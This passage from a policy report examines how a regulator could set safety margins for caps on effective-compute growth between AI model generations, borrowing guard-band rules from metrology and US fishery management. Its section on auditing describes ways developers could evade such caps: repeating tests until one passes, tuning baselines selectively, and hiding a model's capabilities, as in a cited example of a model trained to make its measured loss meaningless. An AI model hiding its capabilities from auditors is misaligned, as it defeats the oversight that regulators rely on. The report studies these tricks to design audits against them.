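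The best small experiments already do better than this. Patel and Han's yearly gain has a 95% range of about 1.4x to 1.7x, a ratio of 1.2, which is narrow enough even for a 2x cap. But that range covers only statistical error in models trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Two careful studies of the same optimizers differ by a factor of 1.3 at a little over a billion parameters, which would be too much for a 2x cap if it were the typical error. Extrapolating to frontier scale adds far more error. The error can stay within a 4x cap only if the developer or an inspector compares the old and new methods near the actual model's scale, using a measure that includes post-training.

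The two parties also have to agree on what counts as hardware. In an example from Byrnes, a company uses its chips at 60% of their rated speed, then buys more chips and sees this fall to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%. Byrnes suspects that developers may record this as a 1.5x gain from better methods, even though outsiders would already have counted the extra chips at full value. Multiplying the two would count the same gain twice, and on a logarithmic scale this error alone would take up 29% of a 4x cap or 58% of a 2x cap. The parties can avoid it by measuring physical compute as operations actually performed and leaving chip utilisation out of the multiplier.

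## How a regulator could set a conservative margin

A regulator who can measure a new model's growth in effective compute still has to decide what to do with a result near the cap. Suppose the cap is 4x and the measurement is 3.8x with an error factor of 1.5. Without other information, there is a 45% chance that the true growth is above the cap. Inspectors face the same problem when they test wastewater for mercury or check a driver's speed, and they have standard rules for it. The calculations below are this report's own unless credited to a source.

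### Rules for accepting a measurement

The international guidance is *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106:2012), produced by a joint committee of measurement and standards bodies and reissued by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). It describes several rules, which differ in where the inspector draws the line between accepting and rejecting a result.

Under simple acceptance, an item passes if its measured value is within the legal limit. An item exactly at the limit then has a 50% chance of passing. Under a 4x cap with an error factor of 1.5, a model whose true growth was 6x would pass 16% of the time. Inspectors who use this rule usually require the measurement to meet a minimum accuracy first. In one example from OIML, two standard errors of the measurement may be at most a third of the largest error the law permits in the instrument under test. Applying the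 same ratio to growth on a logarithmic scale would require an error factor of at most 1.12 for a 2x cap, 1.26 for 4x and 1.35 for 6x.

Under guarded acceptance, an inspector accepts a result only if it is below the limit by a set margin, which metrologists call a guard band. One industrial standard sets this margin at two standard errors, so an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit.

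Guarded rejection sets the threshold for a penalty above the limit, so that an inspector penalises only clear violations. In the guide's example, a police radar has a standard error of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. Officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above. A regulator following this rule with 95% confidence and an error factor of 1.5 would block a model under a 4x cap only if the model measured above 7.8x.

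Guarded acceptance suits decisions about whether a developer may proceed, because a cap is meant to prevent large jumps. Guarded rejection would suit fines, because a regulator should have clear evidence before imposing one.

### The margin on a logarithmic scale

Suppose a model's true growth is exactly K, the cap, and that measurement errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with error factor f. A bell curve has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard errors below the centre. To give this model only a 5% chance of passing, the regulator sets the highest acceptable measurement, A, that far below the cap:

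ln A = ln K − 1.645 ln f

A = K / f^1.645

The last column of the table shows the largest true growth a model can have if the developer wants a 95% chance of passing under a 4x cap. This value is lower than the acceptance limit because the developer also has to allow for a measurement that overstates growth.

| Error factor | Limit under a 2x cap | Limit under a 4x cap | Limit under a 6x cap | True growth that passes a 4x cap 95% of the time |
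|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7x | 3.4x | 5.1x | 2.9x |
| 1.25 | 1.4x | 2.8x | 4.2x | 1.9x |
| 1.5 | 1.03x | 2.05x | 3.1x | 1.05x |
| 2 | 0.64x | 1.3x | 1.9x | 0.41x |

Under a 4x cap, the limit falls below 1x once the error factor exceeds about 2.3, so a model would have to measure as weaker than its predecessor to pass. The threshold is about 1.5 for a 2x cap and 3.0 for a 6x cap.

The formula assumes that the regulator knows f, but an auditor would have to estimate it from a few repeated experiments. In OIML's example of a drug test for livestock, a laboratory used only ten samples to estimate how much its results varied, so it had to replace 1.645 with 1.83. Under a 4x cap with an estimated error factor of 1.5, this change would lower the limit from 2.05x to 1.9x. With only three repeats, the number would be 2.92 and the limit would fall to 1.2x.

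The guide also assumes that the inspector has corrected for every known systematic error. If a test understates growth by a factor of 1.3 and nobody knows, then with an error factor of 1.25, a model exactly at a 4x cap would pass 32% of the time instead of 5%. If the regulator suspects a bias of about that size but doesn't know its direction, it can treat the bias as another source of error. This raises the combined error factor to 1.41 and lowers the limit from 2.8x to 2.3x.

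### Wrongly blocking against wrongly passing

The 5% in the formula is a policy choice. Suppose that wrongly passing a model does r times as much harm as wrongly blocking one. The regulator does least expected harm by passing a model only if the chance that it exceeds the cap is below 1/(1 + r). With a 4x cap and an error factor of 1.5, this gives:

| Harm of wrongly passing compared with wrongly blocking | Accepted chance of exceeding the cap | Highest acceptable measurement |
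|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 4.0x |
| 4 times | 20% | 2.8x |
| 9 times | 10% | 2.4x |
| 19 times | 5% | 2.05x |
| 99 times | 1% | 1.6x |

A regulator has good reasons to treat wrongly passing a model as worse than wrongly blocking one. A blocked developer can measure more precisely and apply again, but a model that passes can speed up research on its successor, and someone may steal it. The next model will also be compared against it, so the excess growth stays in the baseline.

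But a ratio of 19 is hard to defend for small violations. Growth of 4.2x is hardly more dangerous than 4x, and there is no evidence that danger begins at 4x. The 5% rule would also block many lawful models. With an error factor of 1.5, a model that had grown 3x would fail 83% of the time.

Westover and Sheffield prefer false alarms to missed cases when classifying research. But they reject the most cautious definition, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because it would leave no separate allowance for safety research or for serving outside users, and they value both.

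A regulator could instead set the margin to catch large violations. If it allowed at most a 1% chance of passing a model that had grown 8x, the limit would be 3.1x for the same error factor. This would block fewer lawful models than the 5% rule but let more small violations through.

### How US fisheries set their margins

US fishery managers already use a margin of this kind. Scientists estimate an overfishing limit, the catch at which fishing reaches its maximum permitted rate, and managers use it to set the acceptable catch. Under the federal guidelines, reproduced in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019), the rule for setting that catch must account for scientific uncertainty and the managers' risk policy.

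The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) explains that two numbers determine the gap on the Pacific coast. Sigma expresses the scientific uncertainty, and P* is the probability of overfishing that the council chooses to accept. For the stocks with the best data, sigma was then 0.36, equivalent to an error factor of 1.43.

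That is a large error, yet the resulting margin was small. *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (2019) used an acceptable catch of 0.956 times the overfishing limit, which is what a bell curve on the logarithmic scale gives for a P* of 45%. A P* of 5% would lower the acceptable catch to 0.55 times the limit. With a 4x cap, the same two values of P* would give acceptance limits of 3.8x and 2.2x, so the accepted risk can matter as much as the quality of the science.

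Scientists arrived at 0.36 by comparing different assessments of the same fish stocks and measuring how much the results varied. This captures disagreements over data and models that a single study's confidence interval leaves out. An AI regulator could do the same by having two teams measure the same pair of models. If their answers differed by a factor of 1.3, as those of the two optimizer studies did, that would suggest an error factor of about 1.2 for each, although one comparison is weak evidence. The comparison would also miss any errors the two teams shared.

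The old sigma did not directly account for assessments becoming less reliable with age. In 2019 the council adopted higher values that also rise each year as an assessment ages, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service (2019). Because the change widened the gaps, the agency considered phasing in the new catch limits. The penalty for age was still in use in 2023, when the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *SSC's Ecosystem-Based Management and Groundfish Subcommittees Report* (2023) discussed adding ecosystem information to it.

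A probability rule needs an estimate of the whole range of possible limits, as the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *OFL CV Guidance Document* (2019) notes. Where scientists can't produce that estimate, some rules use a fixed default. The Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) lists a rule that bases the catch on 75% of the fishing rate that would give the maximum sustainable yield.

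The comparison with fisheries is imperfect because an overfishing limit has a biological basis, while a 4x cap would be a political choice. AI developers would also produce most of the evidence about their own compliance and would know which results helped them.

### A default that developers can replace

A regulator could adapt the fishery default by publishing a cautious efficiency multiplier that any developer may use without further evidence. A developer who thinks the multiplier is too high could replace it with the result of audited matched experiments.

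For example, suppose the cap is 4x and a generation lasts six months. Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmark scores that efficiency grows sixfold a year, or about 2.4x in six months. If the regulator assumes an error factor of 1.5 for a single generation and uses the upper end of the range, the default efficiency gain is 2.4 × 1.5^1.645, or about 4.8x. A developer on this track could use at most 0.84 times the previous model's physical compute.

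Suppose the developer then measures a multiplier of 1.8 with an error factor of 1.2. The upper end of that range is 2.4x, so the new model could use 1.6 times its predecessor's physical compute. The better measurement almost doubles the developer's hardware allowance, which gives it a strong incentive to pay for the experiments.

The multiplier depends heavily on which published rate the regulator uses. At 3x a year, about the rate in the 2024 regression, the central multiplier is 1.7x in six months. The median rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 4x, which leaves no room for hardware growth even if the regulator adds no margin. The regression omits post-training and the catch-up rate mostly describes followers, so Ho and colleagues' benchmark estimate is the most suitable default of the three, despite its wide range. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold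 yearly gains inside AI companies, which would give 3.2x in six months.

If developers could choose their track freely, those with slow progress would measure it and those with fast progress would stay on the default. A developer who had found a tenfold improvement could report 4.8x, use 0.84 times as much hardware as before and increase effective compute 8.4x. The regulator would therefore need the power to require a measurement whenever a developer's internal results suggested a multiplier above the default.

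### What an auditor would need

To check a measured multiplier, an auditor would need:

- the number of operations used for both models, with the job logs behind it
- the predecessor's code, data and settings in a form that still runs
- the results of every comparison run, including failed and abandoned ones
- a record of how much effort went into tuning each method
- both finished models, to test with the same tools and the same limits on output

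Dean and Larsen designed their logs to check how companies divide their compute, but an auditor could also use them to look for comparison runs that the developer had left out, because each research job would link to the other jobs it started. They also suggest publishing short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

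A developer could repeat a test until the model passed. A model exactly at the cap has a 5% chance of passing one test and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. The regulator should therefore require the developer to register each experiment in advance and report all the results.

A cap would also change the incentives in tuning. Researchers promoting a new method gain from a poorly tuned baseline, which makes the method look better. A developer under a cap would want the improvement to look smaller, and so would gain from tuning the old method carefully and the new one carelessly. An auditor could let a second team retune both methods.

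Deliberate deception is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. They propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They think auditors would probably notice crude tricks, but some changes are ambiguous, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

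The experiments would be expensive, but a frontier developer could afford them. Running the old and new methods three times each at 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the final model's compute would take about 9% of that compute in total, before tuning. Outside inspectors may also be in place soon. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Its proposed metrics cover AI's share of research work, oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute, but they don't include an efficiency multiplier, so a regulator would have to add one.

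### The European allowance for compute estimates

Physical compute is easier to estimate than algorithmic efficiency, but the estimates still contain errors. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models expect a developer's estimate of training compute to be accurate within 30%. Developers may count chips and hours or calculate from the model's design, and they must document their assumptions. The Commission allows for error partly because developers sometimes have to estimate before training is complete.

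This allowance is a minimum standard of accuracy and does not create a safety margin. The threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵ and still be within the permitted error.

A cap compares the compute of two models, and either estimate can be wrong. If a developer understated the new model's compute by 30% and overstated the predecessor's by 30%, a reported fourfold increase would really be 7.4-fold. Errors common to both estimates, such as the same wrong assumption about how fully the chips were used, would cancel. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring the same method for both models and using complete logs once training had finished.

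Logs cover only the training runs an auditor knows about. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, treats undeclared runs as a separate verification problem and discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex model designs.

### Counting post-training

Under the Commission's guidelines, a large model's compute total includes post-training and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. But a developer may leave out the larger model used in distillation and the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

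Even a complete compute total would understate the effect of post-training. Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind compare GPT-4o with o1-high, assuming that OpenAI built o1-high from GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, but scores on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Part of that gain came from letting o1-high reason longer before answering.

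A cap can cover these gains if the auditor measures the finished model. Call the predecessor's physical compute C_old, the new model's C_new, and the amount that the predecessor's methods would need to match the new model C_match. Then:

growth in effective compute = (C_new/C_old) × (C_match/C_new) = C_match/C_old

When the multiplier is measured, the new model's own compute, C_new, cancels out. If the developer omits a teacher model from C_new, measured hardware growth falls, but the measured multiplier rises by the same factor. On the default track, the regulator multiplies reported hardware growth by a fixed number, so the same omission lowers the result. The default track therefore needs stricter rules on what compute to count, including compute used for distillation.

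C_match is hard to measure because pretraining loss misses most of the effect of post-training. The auditor would need a capability score and a way to convert its units into compute, and that conversion is uncertain. A 4x cap corresponds to 0.23 units at Ho and colleagues' average rate, but 0.23 units would mean 3.2x at the rate from the Llama 2 models and 7.0x at the rate from Llama 3.1. A developer would have to measure its own rate by training models of several sizes with the predecessor's full recipe, including post-training.

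Alternatively, the auditor could measure separate multipliers for pretraining and post-training. If their error factors were 1.25 and 1.5, the combined factor would be 1.6, and the limit under a 4x cap would be 1.9x.

A regulator can't test a model before the developer trains it. But Epoch AI notes that developers decide in advance roughly how much compute they will use for training, and that auditors can check the amount afterwards. The regulator could approve a hardware budget based on small comparison runs, then test the finished model before the developer used it for research or sold it.

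### When the default must change

A default based on past averages can become outdated within one generation. In 2026, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a faster fall in OpenAI's loss, which is a reason to check the default. If efficiency gains compounded twice as fast, at 36x a year instead of 6x, the central multiplier for a 6-month generation would rise from 2.4x to 6x. The 4.8x default would then be too low even for an average developer.

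It would help to set a fixed review date and to widen the margin as the estimate ages, as fishery managers do. If each year without new data adds an independent error factor of 1.3 to the original 1.5, the combined factor after two years is 1.7, and the default rises from 4.8x to 6.0x. This allows for gradual drift but not for a sudden change, so the regulator should also review the default whenever an audited measurement exceeds it or developers adopt a new kind of training. Epoch AI argues that periodic updates would be enough if only pretraining methods were improving, but not when the training process keeps changing.

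Audited measurements would be the best source for each update. But if only developers with low multipliers volunteered for audits, their average would pull the default down at every review, so the regulator needs results from developers on both tracks. It could publish the updated figure without revealing which methods produced it, but then outsiders couldn't check the calculation.

### How errors build up over several generations

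A margin that works for one generation can fail over several if the same bias recurs. Suppose a test understates every generation's growth by a factor of 1.3. If the test measures 4x growth in each of four generations, effective compute appears to grow by a factor of 256 but actually grows by a factor of 731, which is 2.9 times as much.

Independent errors build up more slowly because some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. With an error factor of 1.3 per generation, the factor for the total is 1.7 after four generations and reaches 2.9 only after sixteen. If the regulator calculates growth from the difference between successive capability scores, random errors hardly build up. A score that is too high for one model overstates that model's growth and understates the next one's by the same amount. A bias that increases with every model, such as one caused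 by training each model more closely to the tests, would not cancel.

The margin for each generation gives some protection against a recurring bias. With an error factor of 1.25, the acceptance limit under a 4x cap is 2.8x. Even if the test understates growth by a factor of 1.3, a model that measures 2.8x has grown by about 3.6x on average, which is still below the cap. But when there is no bias, applying the full margin every time is stricter than necessary to limit total growth. A single 5% margin on the growth over four generations would allow measurements averaging 3.3x per generation.

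The regulator could avoid chaining by comparing every new model directly with one fixed reference. Each comparison would contain only one measurement error. But gains that depend on scale would distort the result, as in the earlier comparison with the LSTM. Each new comparison would also require extrapolating the old method's scaling curve further. An error of 0.05 in the multiplier formula's exponent changes the result by a factor of 1.07 over a 4x range of compute and 1.3 over a 256x range.

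As a compromise, the regulator could keep the same reference for a few generations and then replace it, measuring the old and new references side by side. If it did this every four generations, sixteen generations would need four links. With an independent error factor of 1.3 per link, the error factor for the total would be 1.7, compared with 2.9 for sixteen links. The regulator could also use the fixed reference as a check, and investigate if it disagreed with the chained total by more than measurement error and known scale effects could explain.

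### Whether the margin leaves a workable cap

The argument against such caps is that a safe margin takes up most of the growth they permit. From 2014 to 2023, effective compute grew about 14x a year on Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimates, or 3.7x in six months. A model that kept to that pace would comply with a 4x cap on 6-month generations. But with an error factor of 1.25 and the 5% rule, it would have a 9% chance of passing. Under a 2x cap with the same error, a developer that wanted a 95% chance of passing would have to make its new model slightly weaker than the old one.

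Critics could add that the regulator would be stopping models out of ignorance, without evidence that they were dangerous. Meanwhile, developers would keep improving their methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused improvements could leak to other companies, or allow a very fast jump if a developer broke the rules or the regulator relaxed them. A cap on effective compute has this problem too, because it limits the models a developer may train without limiting its research into better methods.

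The regulator can choose the legal cap with the margin in mind. To accept measurements up to 4x with an error factor of 1.25, it could set the cap at 5.8x. It would then block fewer models, but would openly accept a larger possible jump. This works if growth of nearly 6x is tolerable, but not if the regulator has a reason to insist on 4x.

Larsen and colleagues make a more general case for imperfect limits while discussing a limit on pretraining loss, which they support despite its loopholes. In their view, a build-up of unused methods makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. They also expect that improving an initial standard would be easier than creating one from nothing. This is a fair argument for a voluntary or provisional cap, but a weaker one for a binding cap, because a developer blocked by a poor measurement is harmed immediately.

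The regulator could also use the margin to decide which models need more testing. With an error factor of 1.25 and a 4x cap, it could accept a model that measured below 2.8x, refuse one above 5.8x and order further tests for anything in between. The livestock laboratory in the OIML guide similarly treats a high first result as a reason for a confirmatory test. Averaging four independent measurements would reduce an error factor of 1.5 to 1.22 and raise the acceptance limit from 2.05x to 2.9x.

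Repeated tests reduce only random error. They would not correct an error that every test shared, such as a badly tuned baseline or a wrong extrapolation. No developer has published matched tests near frontier scale that would show what error factor is achievable.
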